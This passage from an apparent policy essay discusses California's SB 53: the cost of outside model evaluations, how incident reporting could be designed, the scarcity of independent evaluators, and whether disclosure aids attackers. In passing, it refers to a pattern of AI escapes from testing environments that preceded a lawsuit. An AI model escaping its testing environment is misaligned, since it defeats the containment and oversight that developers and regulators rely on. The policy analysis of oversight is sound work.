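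Small developers can fairly object to the cost of outside evaluations, but the objection is weak for the companies with the heaviest duties under SB 53, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A hypothetical $5 million evaluation would take less than 1 percent of such a company's yearly revenue. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

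Careful design can also reduce the burden of reporting. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice while a company is still dealing with an incident, followed by a full report. They also favour periodic reports over a new one for each release, partly because a company in a hurry to launch has a reason to rush its assessment. They warn against making the duty to report depend on whether a company has done a risk assessment, since a company could then avoid reporting by not doing one. SB 53 has this problem because it requires developers to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of internal use. The law also requires large developers to address internal use in their frameworks, which limits the problem, but they still decide how thorough the assessment should be.

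The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve. A handful of organisations can do this work, and the White House deadline will send several large companies to them at the same time. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, Ziosi (2026) argues that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. The state has begun by passing laws to create a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations. Government evaluators would avoid some conflicts of interest, but the government would have to recruit them from the same small pool of experts.

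Scarcity also gives the companies influence over the evaluators. An organisation that needs a developer's permission to study its models has some reason not to offend the developer. Under a voluntary system, METR had to accept OpenAI's limits or do without access. A requirement that developers admit evaluators, which Amodei now supports, would weaken that influence.

Another objection is that disclosure can help attackers. This clearly applied to the cryptographic weaknesses, where even the name of a vulnerable algorithm might have shown skilled attackers where to look. It is a much weaker reason to hide that an incident happened. A monthly count of escapes from testing environments would give attackers almost no help, and it would have alerted legislators to a pattern long before Bonta's lawsuit did. Public discussion can also be useful. Arnold and Llerena note that outside experts, including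 employees of OpenAI's competitors, asked many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face breach.

The best argument for the present laws is that self-reports are better than none. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers warn that governments that act early may choose bad rules and those that wait may act too late. They present SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because it is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules. It has already done so in one respect, since the Midas Project would have had much less to check OpenAI against without a published framework.

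But a self-report can mislead a reader who doesn't know what it leaves out. A legislator who had missed the news in 2026 could reasonably take a summary that listed no incidents to mean that nothing had gone wrong. Arnold and Llerena's proposal to require reports of unexpected behaviour, even when nobody gets hurt, would reduce this danger.

Better information might still not change many votes. In 2024 eight California members of Congress urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, which was stronger than SB 53 and would have required yearly outside audits. They called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", and Newsom vetoed it. After the Hugging Face breach, Mission Local asked the members about that letter. Most declined to comment or didn't reply, and two, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, had no regrets. Khanna said he preferred federal regulation, so he may have taken the breach seriously and still thought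 SB 1047 was the wrong response.
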